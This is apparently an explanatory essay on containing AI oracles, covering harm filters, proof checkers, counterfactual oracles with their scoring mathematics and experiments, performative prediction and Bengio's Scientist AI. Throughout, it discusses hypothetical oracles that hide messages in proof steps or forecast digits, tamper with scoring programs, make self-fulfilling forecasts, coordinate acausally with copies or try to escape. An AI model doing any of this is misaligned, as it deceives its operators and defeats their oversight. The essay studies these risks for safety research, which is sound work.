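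The detector worked best when it acted by itself and told the agents nothing. This result may somewhat overstate its effectiveness, because in this condition the same agent was the imposter for a whole game, so removing it once solved the problem. The imposter also had the same abilities as its teammates, and a superintelligent one would presumably be harder to catch. Still, the results favour a filter that stays out of the conversation and can block an answer over one that only advises the people reading it.

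### Can a program recognise every harmful program?

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can be an ideal filter, one that detects harm in anything an AI produces, including computer programs. They built on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose a checker called Harm could always determine correctly whether a program would cause harm. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step exactly when T stops, so Harm's answer about the new program would show whether T stops. Since this works for any T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable, so Harm can't exist.

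This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a filter can still block all harmful programs by passing only what it can verify and rejecting everything else. For example, it might reject any program with a loop unless it can show that the loop ends. A filter that always returns a result and never passes a harmful program must therefore reject some harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They consider this useless for containing a superintelligence, which would need to run programs of every kind and take in the state of the world to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This is a strong objection to verifying the AI itself but a much weaker one to filtering its answers, because operators can decide how simple an answer has to be. If the oracle may only name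 one of 32 companies, people can consider each possible answer without a general method for recognising harm. They may misjudge some answers, but Turing's result doesn't rule out judging all 32 correctly.

Readers had a similar dispute under Christiano's post. One claimed that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a filter complex enough to be useful could never be secure. The theorem says that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. Others replied that finding a proof and checking one are different tasks. A checker examines only the proof it receives and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

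### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* noted in 2017 that writing proofs in this form was often harder than the most rigorous ordinary mathematics, so people mainly used proof assistants to verify critical software and hardware. AI has since made writing such proofs much faster. For example, OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, and that a version in the proof assistant Lean followed the next day.

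Anyone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true can accept Lean's result without reading the proof. Arguments, promises and threats that would win over a gatekeeper have no effect on Lean. The AI can still withhold a proof, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem unless Lean has a flaw.

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than confirmation that the theorem is true. As a reader of Christiano's post pointed out, a proof of a major theorem often matters most for the general ideas it introduces. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, led within a few years to a proof of a much broader conjecture. But people would have to read an AI's proof to learn such ideas from it, and that would expose them to the channel the checker had let them avoid.

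A valid proof can carry a message in steps it doesn't need. If the AI can include or leave out each of ten unnecessary lemmas (small results proved along the way), its choices carry ten bits. If a proof needs ten lemmas that can come in any order, their order can carry nearly 22 bits. A program could delete the unused steps and put the rest in a standard order. It would be much harder to remove the AI's choice between two quite different proofs, which is the choice Christiano's method was meant to remove.

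People also have to check that the AI proved the statement they had in mind. Suppose they ask for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A useless program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Operators should therefore write the statement themselves, or at least read it closely, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. This is harder for some properties than for sorting, which is easy to define, because nobody has a complete formal definition of a safe machine or a harmless drug.

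The checker may contain errors too, and a hostile AI would have a reason to look for them. In 2010 a reader of Christiano's post said that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line checker would have roughly a 10% chance of containing an error, though most errors wouldn't let a false proof through. Operators could run each proof through two checkers written by different teams, so that the AI would need a proof that exploited errors in both.

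None of this helps the investment fund. A proof assistant can't check which of the 32 companies will do best next week, because no set of axioms determines the answer.

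## How does a counterfactual oracle work?

The investment fund can't get a proof of a company's future profit, but it can change how it rewards the oracle for forecasting that profit. An oracle whose reward depends on what happens after people read its answer has a reason to influence those people. A fixed reward would remove that reason, but it would also remove the oracle's reason to be accurate. A counterfactual oracle instead earns a reward for accuracy only on rare, random occasions when nobody reads its answer. It can't tell in advance which occasions those will be, so it does best to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer.

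### One run, step by step

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, described the design in an early version of the paper he later revised with O'Rourke. Suppose the fund wants to know how much profit a company will make this month. The episode runs as follows:

1. The employee enters the question as a quantity that a program can look up later, in this case the profit figure the company will publish at the end of the month.
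2. The oracle writes its forecast to a store inside the box.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast. The fund might give this erasure event a probability of 1%.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle immediately gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then does the employee see the forecast.
5. If there is an erasure, the employee gets a blank page. A program inside the box waits for the published figure, compares it with the stored forecast and pays the oracle a reward for accuracy. Then the episode ends.

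"Erasure" is a slightly misleading name, since the program keeps the forecast to score it. In machine-learning terms, erasure means that the episode has become a training episode, as Wei Dai explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

The random draw has to come after the forecast. An oracle with access to the result of the draw could give its best forecast when nobody would read the answer and output anything at all the rest of the time. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme in which the learning system answers first and can't predict which answers will count.

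A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, objected that the oracle could put the same escape message in every answer and somebody would eventually read it. Armstrong replied that the early shutdown ends the episode before anybody reads the answer, so a release would come too late to add to the oracle's reward. Like the low-bandwidth design, this defense depends on the oracle caring only about the current episode.

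### From a detonator to an oracle

The idea of a counterfactual oracle grew out of a different problem. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI that planned to betray people would first take control of the explosives or of the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off, so that it would have no reason to take control of either.

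His method changes the AI's utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how much the AI values it. The detonator works through a random physical event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives nearly every time. For outcomes in which they go off, Armstrong replaces the original utility u with

v = u − U(explosion) + U(no explosion),

where each U is the average utility over outcomes with the same history up to the random event. If the AI expects a utility of 10 when the explosives fail and 0 when they work, the formula adds 10 to every outcome with an explosion. The average is then 10 either way, and the AI gains nothing by cutting the wires. The operators don't have to understand what else the AI values, although they do need access to its utility function.

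The altered AI behaves as if the explosives were certain to fail. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that operators could get the same behaviour by making the AI believe that the explosives were certain to fail. Armstrong preferred to change the utilities, because an AI with a false belief might work out that people had planted it, or see something it thought impossible. In the same discussion, he suggested sending an oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them. The oracle would then be indifferent to the consequences of its answers, as the other AI was to the explosives.

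The commenter doubted that ignoring the explosives would make the AI much safer, since the AI would still avoid alarming a person who might have other ways to shut it down. Making an AI indifferent to one event doesn't change its other interests. A counterfactual oracle likewise still has an interest in anything that could raise its score while its answer is hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, proved a general version of the equivalence. If an AI gets the same constant reward whenever an event Z happens, it acts as though Z were impossible. In their coin-betting analogy, someone certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will someone whose total reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads. For the oracle, Z is the event that somebody reads the answer, and the constant reward is zero.

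The proof requires that the AI can't influence the probability of Z. Suppose the program subtracts points for errors, so that a perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores below zero. The oracle gets zero whenever people read its answer, so it would do better without erasures and would prevent them if it could tamper with the random device. If the scoring rule gave only positive rewards, it would tamper with the device to cause erasures instead. In 2010 Armstrong had already recommended using a quantum measurement rather than events whose probability might change as the AI learned more.

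### The mathematics

The oracle's reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here I_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's forecast, and S is the score for accuracy. The expected reward is therefore

P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E],

where 𝔼[… | E] means the average over cases in which the erasure happens. The probability P(E) multiplies the expected score of every forecast equally, so the best forecast is the same whether erasures happen 1% or 10% of the time. The forecast also has no effect on F in these cases, because nobody sees it.

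S has to be a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true expectation earns the best expected score. One such rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². To see why it works, let m be the expectation of F given an erasure, 𝔼[F | E], and split the error into two parts:

F − o = (F − m) + (m − o).

When we square this and take the average, the cross term 2(F − m)(m − o) disappears, because F − m averages zero. That leaves

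𝔼[(F − o)² | E] = 𝔼[(F − m)² | E] + (m − o)².

The oracle can't change the first term, which measures how unpredictable F is. The second term is smallest when o = m. The oracle's best answer is therefore 𝔼[F | E], the value it would expect if nobody read its forecast.

Suppose a company's profit without an announcement is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Forecasting 6 gives an average squared error of 4, forecasting 7 gives 5, and forecasting either 4 or 8 gives 8.

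Some natural scoring rules aren't proper in this sense. If the profit has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 10, its expectation is 4. But an oracle that lost points in proportion to the distance between forecast and result would do better to forecast 0, which misses by 4 on average, than 4, which misses by 4.8.

The fund can ask for a probability by defining F as 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, since the expectation of F is then the event's probability. It can also ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores. Armstrong sets no limit on how much a counterfactual oracle may say, whereas a low-bandwidth oracle depends on such a limit.

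The fund has to be more careful if the oracle chooses what to forecast. Suppose the fund asks which of the 32 companies is most likely to come first, and with what probability, then scores the probability by squared error. If the oracle reports the probability accurately, its expected penalty is 0.25 for a company with a 50% chance but only 0.0099 for one with a 1% chance. The oracle would therefore do best to name a company with almost no chance of coming first.

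Armstrong avoids this by using another family of proper scoring rules,

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o),

where g is an increasing convex function and g′ is its slope. For probabilities, g(o) = o² gives a score of 2oF − o². An honest report of a probability p then has an expected score of p², which is 0.25 for the 50% company and 0.0001 for the 1% company, so the oracle names the likeliest winner.

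### Why the escape message loses its value

Suppose that a forecast of 1,000 would act as e, the output that gets the oracle released in the escape model, and that the company's profit without an announcement will be 6. If people read the forecast, the oracle has already received a reward of zero. If the forecast is erased, nobody releases the oracle, and the program records a squared error of 994², or nearly a million. At a 1% chance of erasure, the expected reward for e is about −9,900, compared with zero for an accurate forecast of 6.

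*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the same thing with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary forecaster, arrows run from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward, so a self-fulfilling prediction can increase the reward. The diagram of a counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world. The answer affects the real copy, but the reward depends on the other copy, in which nobody reads the answer, so no path leads from the answer through people's reactions to the reward.

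This removes the incentive to send an escape message but doesn't make such a message impossible. An oracle that is still learning may try outputs almost at random, and people read nearly all of them. In the comments on *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a 2019 post, one reader worried that the oracle might stumble on an escape message. Another replied that the chance would be infinitesimal with nothing pushing the oracle towards one. That seems right for a long persuasive text, but it is less reassuring about harmful content, because an accurate answer can lead people to do damage without any such coincidence.

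The incentive could also return in a weak form. Armstrong considers an oracle that mostly maximizes its current reward but gives a very small weight to later episodes. It might hide a code in the last digits of its forecasts. Changing 6.0000 to 6.0007 adds only 0.00000049 to the squared error, and only in the 1% of cases that the program scores, so even a very small weight on later episodes could outweigh the penalty. Armstrong proposes allowing fewer digits. If the oracle must give a whole number, forecasting 7 instead of 6 adds about two million times as much to the squared error. The oracle could still choose freely between 6 and 7 whenever its true expectation was exactly 6.5.

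### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tried the design on 26 fictional companies named after the letters of the alphabet. Without a published forecast, average profits ranged from 23 for company A to −2 for company Z, with random variation. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, forecast the profit of a company picked at random. As in the earlier example of a self-fulfilling forecast, publishing the forecast changed the profit to 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been, plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased.

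The table applies this rule to a company with an unannounced profit of 6.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Squared error if people read it | Squared error after an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 17.64 | 36 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |

A counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts 6 rather than the self-confirming 10.5. Armstrong reports the rise from 6 to 7.8. The other figures in the table, including 10.5, follow from his rule.

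During training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell steadily. Its error on published forecasts started lower, because publishing even a bad forecast moves the profit towards it, but then stopped falling. This is because, under the rule, even a perfectly trained network would miss the profit after publication by about 30% of what the company would have made without it, or 1.8 for a company that would have made 6. Averaged over all 26 companies, its squared error would be about 15.5 on published forecasts and 1 on hidden ones.

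In the same paper, Armstrong trained another network to name the most profitable of 14 companies and scored it on their profits after the announcement. Being named added 10 to a company's profits if it was in one half of the list (A, C, E and so on) and subtracted 10 if it was in the other half. The best strategy was nearly always to name a company from the half that gained, even if one from the other half would have earned more without an announcement. The network made more mistakes than when announcements had no effect, because this rule is harder to learn.

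The experiment confirms that a system can learn the unannounced profits from hidden forecasts alone. But neither network could plan or knew anything about people, so the experiment can't show whether a system able to manipulate its readers would refrain from doing so.

### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

People don't read a hidden answer, but a program still processes it to compute the score. An answer that exploited a fault in that program could get a perfect score, and the hidden answers are the only ones that are scored. A critic in the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that the design only moves the difficulty, because operators now need a machine that can withstand a superintelligence, and they can't look for tampering if they have promised not to look at the answer.

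Another participant suggested keeping the scorer too simple to attack, for instance by having it measure only the distance between the answer and a recorded figure. This seems a good reply when the answer is a number of fixed length. Scoring a written answer is riskier, because the program has to judge how similar two texts are and may itself be a neural network. Operators could also read the hidden answers once the rewards were settled, and might find signs of tampering, but too late to prevent it.

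The fund also has to define F and its source before the episode starts so that the program can measure it, and the episode can't end until the figure is available. A forecast of profits ten years from now would need a ten-year episode. Armstrong allows for people to supply the figure when there is no public record, but they would have to grade the outcome dispassionately and without knowing the oracle's prediction.

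Feedback is scarce because the oracle gets a score only once every 1/P(E) episodes on average. With one question a month and a 1% chance of erasure, that is about once every eight years. A 10% chance would give a score about every ten months, but the fund would lose one answer in ten. Participants in the discussion suggested training the oracle on past data first, then using the erasures to keep it up to date.

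They also disagreed about the zero rewards. One thought that thousands of them could mislead the oracle so badly that it never learned anything, and that the oracle should skip those episodes, as the network in the experiment did. He reported that Armstrong thought the zeros would at most slow the learning. In principle, the zeros are harmless, because they fall on good and bad answers equally often. If two answers would average −4 and −5 when scored, they average −0.04 and −0.05 over all episodes, so the better answer still has the higher average. But the difference is a hundred times smaller and much easier to lose in random variation, so skipping seems the better choice.

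### Asking a second oracle

An employee who gets a blank page may put the same question to a second counterfactual oracle. If she publishes its forecast of 6, the company makes 7.8. If the first oracle can foresee this, it will forecast 7.8, because that is the profit when its own answer stays hidden. In the 99% of episodes in which people read the first oracle's answer, the profit then becomes 8.88. With a third oracle in reserve, the first would forecast 8.88, and with a fourth, about 9.5. Each extra oracle moves the forecast closer to 10.5, the number the design was meant to avoid.

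Armstrong therefore requires the user to wait until the outcome is known before asking again. Her behavior after an erasure determines what the oracle tells her at all other times. A reader of *Oracle paper* asked why the oracle couldn't assume that all its later answers would be erased too. Armstrong answered that the probability of n erasures in a row is P(E)^n, which is one in a million for three erasures at 1% each. The oracle would base every answer on that very unlikely world, in which the user would probably behave strangely out of frustration. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer.

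Other people's oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose two funds run identical oracles with separate random devices. When one fund's forecast stays hidden, the other fund still publishes its own 99% of the time, and the profit reacts to that. If the company would have made 6 without any announcement, a forecast o that is accurate under these conditions has to satisfy

o = 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o) + 0.01 × 6,

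which gives about 10.4. If the funds used the same random draw, so that both forecasts disappeared together, the answer would be 6 again. But everybody with an oracle that forecasts this company would have to join the arrangement.

Longer answers could carry a message from a hostile AI, which would be worse than a distorted number. Under *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for good questions to ask an oracle, one participant proposed asking it to predict the message he would write to himself a week later if it stayed silent. People could see further ahead by passing messages back through a chain of such predictions. But if the oracles' silence eventually allowed a hostile AI to arise, that AI could write its own message, and the oracles would faithfully predict it to people in the present. The participants suggested breaking the chain by not using oracles for as many days as the erased forecast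 covered. A hostile AI that arose within a single forecast period could still get its message through.

### An answer about a different world

Even when the oracle works as intended, it describes a world in which it gave no answer. A commenter on *The germ of an idea*, another of Armstrong's posts, pointed out that this world becomes less relevant as the oracle becomes more useful. A month without a forecast is much like any other if only a few analysts use the forecasts, but it might bring panic if the whole market depends on them. The oracle would then be forecasting profits during a panic that doesn't happen when its answer is released.

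A counterfactual oracle has an advantage in giving warnings, because it loses no reward when people avert the danger it predicts. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want predictions that will turn out to be false. If the oracle predicts that a dam will fail, engineers can repair the dam. An oracle rewarded for being right after people had read its answer would lose reward if its warning led to the repair, and might do better by not mentioning any danger that people could avert.

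### Erasure inside the AI's model

Holtman proposes a variant in which real people always receive their answer. The system first learns a model of how the world changes after people see various texts on a screen. It then makes a copy of the model in which the screen is always blank, and works out which answer would best describe what happens next in that copy. It displays this answer on the real screen. For the company with an unannounced profit of 6, the copy should predict 6, so the system displays 6.

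The fund no longer loses any answers, but the system has to predict what follows a blank screen without having seen one. The rule from Armstrong's experiment shows how this can go wrong. A system that had seen many published forecasts could learn that each extra point in the forecast adds 0.6 to the profit. It might then treat silence as a forecast of zero and predict a profit of 4.2. Nothing in its records would reveal that the correct figure is 6, because announcing zero lowers the profit while announcing nothing does not change it.

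Holtman sees the real erasures in the original design as exploration, in which a learning system tries an action to find out what happens. He suggests that a more advanced system could instead learn from occasions when people asked about something else. An answer about the weather gives people no more information about a company's profit than a blank screen would. This approach might work for a fund that asks about a different company every month, but not for one that always asks about the same company.

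Holtman's variant doesn't remove the problem of the second oracle. If people in the modelled world usually consult another oracle when their screen is blank, the system will predict the results of that consultation. The variant also gives up a useful check, because operators no longer erase real answers and see what happens when nobody gets one. They could occasionally blank the screen to test the system's predictions, but they would lose those answers, as they do in the original design.

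## Would a trained AI really ignore the effects of its answers?

A counterfactual oracle has no reason to influence its readers if it maximises exactly the reward its designers wrote down. But developers can't directly give a neural network that reward as its goal. They use it to adjust the network until its answers score well, and networks with different aims can give equally good answers during training. The difference in aims may appear only when people read the answers and act on them.

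### What training on unread answers can settle

Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design as supervised learning, in which a program compares a model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Unusually, the training examples are a random sample of the questions people really ask. The model answers before the random draw, so it can't be accurate in training and manipulative towards readers unless it can predict the draw. Wei Dai quotes *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which concludes that a model that behaves well in training must then behave well in use.

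This argument fails if the two kinds of episode differ in any way the model can detect. Developers often switch off random parts of a network while training it, a technique called dropout, and use the whole network afterwards. LawZero, an AI safety organisation, describes research on whether a model could use such differences to detect that it is in training, whatever question it is asked. The investment fund could reduce this risk by training its oracle without dropout and scoring the forecast that the employee would otherwise have seen.

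"Behaving well" also means only that the hidden answers were accurate. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner worried that an oracle might tamper with its scoring. In response, Wei Dai distinguished several models that the same training could produce. One tries to match the profit that the company publishes. Another tries to make the scoring program record a low error, and would tamper with the program if it could. A third tries to match the published profit but would just as readily change what the company publishes. As long as they can't reach the program or the company, all of them give the same forecasts, so the training can't distinguish between them. The designers want a model that acts as if it had no influence on the published figure even when it does, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

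Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't push a model towards tampering. It makes small changes in whatever direction would have reduced the latest error, so a model that faked a zero error would stop changing. Such training wouldn't teach a model to tamper, but it also wouldn't remove the habit from a model that had acquired it some other way.

### Does the oracle's aim end with the episode?

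Armstrong's designs also need an oracle that cares only about the current episode. Shutting it down before anyone reads its answer ends the episode but doesn't give the oracle that aim. Michaël Trazzi raised this problem in 2019. He argued that a capable oracle would know that nearly identical copies of itself would soon face similar questions, and that if it wanted those copies to succeed, it would still have a reason to escape. Another participant replied that an oracle that counts only what its answer causes within the episode has no such reason. Trazzi agreed, but pointed out that the oracle's objective has to include this limit.

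Whether training produces this limit depends partly on the method. Ofer, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, imagined developers who replace a network with a random one whenever it gets an answer wrong. Suppose one network answers honestly and is right 90% of the time, while another uses its answers to bring about easier questions and is right 99.9% of the time. The honest network has a 35% chance of surviving ten questions, compared with 99% for the other. The developers would probably end up with a network that manipulates them, even though they judged every episode separately.

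Christiano answered that most commonly used training methods do converge, at least roughly, on maximising each episode's reward separately. Ofer later withdrew the argument for common methods such as gradient descent, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary ones, which keep the most successful of many models. Evan Hubinger was less reassured. He suggested that an aim extending past the episode might be simpler for a network to learn than one that stops where its trainers end the episode, so training could produce the wrong aim without ever rewarding it.

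### Several predictors that fit the same records

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, considers an oracle that learns from historical data that its forecasts never influenced. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing, but the chance rises to 99% if a trusted oracle forecasts failure, because customers rush to withdraw their money. All the models in the table could have been equally good at forecasting past bank failures.

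| What the model learned to do | What it forecasts when customers will read the answer |
|---|---|
| Predict while ignoring its own influence | 30% |
| Report a probability that will be accurate once announced | 30% or 99%, with no preference |
| Get the best expected score on this question | 99% |
| Get the best total score over all its questions | Whatever leads to easier questions later, even if it is wrong about this bank |
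| Be as accurate as possible in hindsight | Either figure, followed by any available action that makes it come true |

Rubi and Johannes call a model that ignores its own influence "consequence-blind" and consider it the safest kind. In 2023, they wrote that nobody knew how to make training favour such a model. They thought training might well produce a model that optimises only for the current question, but they knew of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

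They had one reason to hope that a model would report its honest estimate instead of maximising its score. Both kinds of model have to estimate the probabilities, but one that maximises its score must also calculate what to report, and that extra step would not have improved its score on old records. If training favours simpler models, it should therefore favour honest ones. An honest model could still announce 99%, though, because that forecast would also be accurate.

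A model that is asked about a world in which nobody reads its answer can still recognise that the answer will influence the real world. Rubi and Johannes compare such a model to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, knows that both are fictional, and picks the answer that will impress their friends. Erasures penalise an oracle for choosing its answer this way only if the answer that has the desired effect is also less accurate.

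### Why accuracy isn't neutral

If an event has probability p and the oracle forecasts p, its squared error is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. The expected error is therefore

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

For the bank, the oracle's expected error is 0.21 if it announces 30% and 0.0099 if it announces 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the error is about 21 times smaller if the oracle causes the failure. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) notes that all strictly proper scoring rules, those with only one best forecast, favour extreme probabilities in this way.

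A model might use its forecasts to influence events even if nobody rewarded this on purpose. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever models had the best records, including those that made their own forecasts come true. A model that learned to maximise its score on old records might keep doing so once it could influence events.

The classical theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasters can't influence the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption openly. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that without this assumption, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model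 of yes-or-no predictions.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. Suppose a second bank's chance of failing is 15% plus half of whatever the oracle forecasts. The only accurate forecast is 30%, because 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30, and its expected error is 0.21. If the oracle forecasts 0%, the chance of failure is 15% and the expected error is only 0.15. The oracle therefore scores best by forecasting 0%, which is inaccurate but makes failure less likely than the accurate forecast would.

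Oesterheld and colleagues showed that every strictly proper rule has such cases, even when there is only one accurate forecast. If the world's reaction to forecasts varies smoothly and at random, an accurate forecast almost never scores best, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also showed that, for squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast misses the true probability by at most the forecast's distance from 50% times the strength of the reaction. For the second bank this limit is 50 × 0.5 = 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 15.

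If a question has only two outcomes and the designers know a limit on how strongly the world reacts to a forecast, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the errors as small as they like. But the stakes under this rule are very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare them to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near a half. If several forecasts would be accurate, the rule also favours either the highest or the lowest of them. They proved that no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes.

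A different training method can remove the incentive to influence events. The developers hold the world's reaction fixed while they improve the forecast, then observe the new reaction and repeat. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. If the AI repeatedly updates its forecast to match the resulting probability, a starting forecast of 50% falls to 10%, while one of 70% rises to 90%. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even though the AI doesn't choose the outcome to improve its score.

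### Making predictors compete

People can also ask the oracle what would happen under each action they might take, and then choose one. Each forecast describes a fixed action, but the oracle can influence which action they choose. Hudson gives an example equivalent to this one. A manager has two plans, A with a 50% chance of success and B with a 25% chance. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and only the chosen plan counts. If the oracle is honest, the manager chooses A, and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B, so the lie about A is never tested and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56.

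Hudson proposes asking two oracles and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. The manager believes the more favorable forecast for each plan. If one oracle understates plan A and the second is honest, the manager still chooses A, and the first oracle's expected score is 0.22 below the second's. An oracle gains nothing by steering the manager to a more predictable plan, because that raises both scores equally. Hudson proved that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this if it treats all outcomes alike, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

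In a small experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained networks and deliberately rewarded them for influencing the user's choice. Without competition, the networks became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions the user chose but worse across all eight actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both the predictions and the user's results continued to improve.

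The proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. If they had another reason to favour plan B, they could tell the same lie about plan A and each score zero, the same as if both were honest. Either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth while the other lied, so competition would still deter them unless plan B was worth more than 0.22 to them.

### Coordination without communication

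Oracles that reason alike may cooperate without exchanging any messages. Suppose two copies of an oracle forecast different banks. Each can add something to its answer that makes the other's bank almost certain to fail, but doing so adds 0.05 to its own expected error. Each has an expected error of 0.21 if neither does this and about 0.06 if both do. An oracle that takes its copy's answer as given has no reason to accept the extra 0.05. But an oracle that expects its copy to choose the same way it does will compare 0.06 with 0.21 and cooperate. This reasoning is "acausal" because the oracle treats its choice as evidence about the copy's choice, although neither causes the other.

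The copy could also be the same oracle in an earlier or later episode. Rubi and Johannes warn that acausal reasoning could therefore undo the benefit of an oracle caring only about the current episode. Testing the oracle on old records wouldn't reveal the danger, because a capable acausal oracle would forecast them exactly as a causal one does.

Some of Armstrong's remedies for other problems would help here. If the operators used a single random draw to hide both forecasts, neither oracle could affect the other's bank in the only cases that count toward their reward. This works less well for forecasts made at different times, because people have already read last month's answer when the operators hide this month's. Allowing only coarse answers, such as whole numbers, would leave an oracle less room to add anything to its forecast.

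In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) proposed building an oracle that is certain its outputs affect nothing. The aim is to stop it from deliberately exploiting a hardware fault while it works. SilentCal thought the answers themselves would still need a separate safeguard, such as Armstrong's. If the oracle accidentally took over other computers and received their results, it would have to attribute those results to something else, probably another AI just like itself.

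SilentCal thought the remaining danger was that the oracle would cooperate with this imagined twin by trying to escape, but expected each to leave the effort to the other. SilentCal also conceded that the proposal couldn't work for an AI that learns by trying things at random and repeating whatever succeeds, since such an AI can exploit its influence without believing that it has any.

### Predicting what a hostile AI will write

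An oracle can deliver a dangerous message even if it has exactly the aim its designers intended. If a hostile AI will write the text that people ask the oracle to predict, the most accurate answer is that AI's message.

Wei Dai lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave open, and notes that a hostile government could exploit an oracle in the same way. In a stranger version, the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose owners will change the correct answers at a chosen moment. Better scoring doesn't help in either case, because the dangerous text is the right answer. Asking for a number instead of text would leave much less room for a message, and a shorter episode would give a hostile AI less time to arise.

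### A predictor meant to have no goals

Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to prevent unwanted aims from forming. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its estimates are intended to match the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of evidence.

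A language model that learns to continue human writing may also pick up the drives behind it, such as self-preservation. The Predictor's training data would instead record statements as claims, for example that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. It would treat a threat or a boast as an event to explain and would have no reason to imitate it.

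Developers also must not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor according to what happens when people use them. They may record those events as evidence for a later Predictor, but not for the current one. Each Predictor could still influence the data its successor learns from, but it would not be rewarded for doing so.

Bengio and colleagues demand more than accuracy because a Predictor can influence outcomes even when its forecasts are accurate. In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals whatever the Predictor announces, between 25% and 75%. A Predictor could announce 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, yet the number would drift towards 5 and stay near it.

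Bengio and colleagues define neutrality by requiring the Predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike. If it announces 75% at −3, it must announce 25% at 3, so it can't push the number towards 5 from both sides. They acknowledge that it could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. A half-trained Predictor will break the rule by accident, so they require only that the training process doesn't favour one mirror image over the other.

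The first bank again has two forecasts that would be accurate once announced, 30% and 99%. Here separate program code, rather than the Predictor, chooses between them. It follows written rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm, and would announce 30%. The code also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk. Someone still has to define harm, but people can inspect the rules behind the choice.

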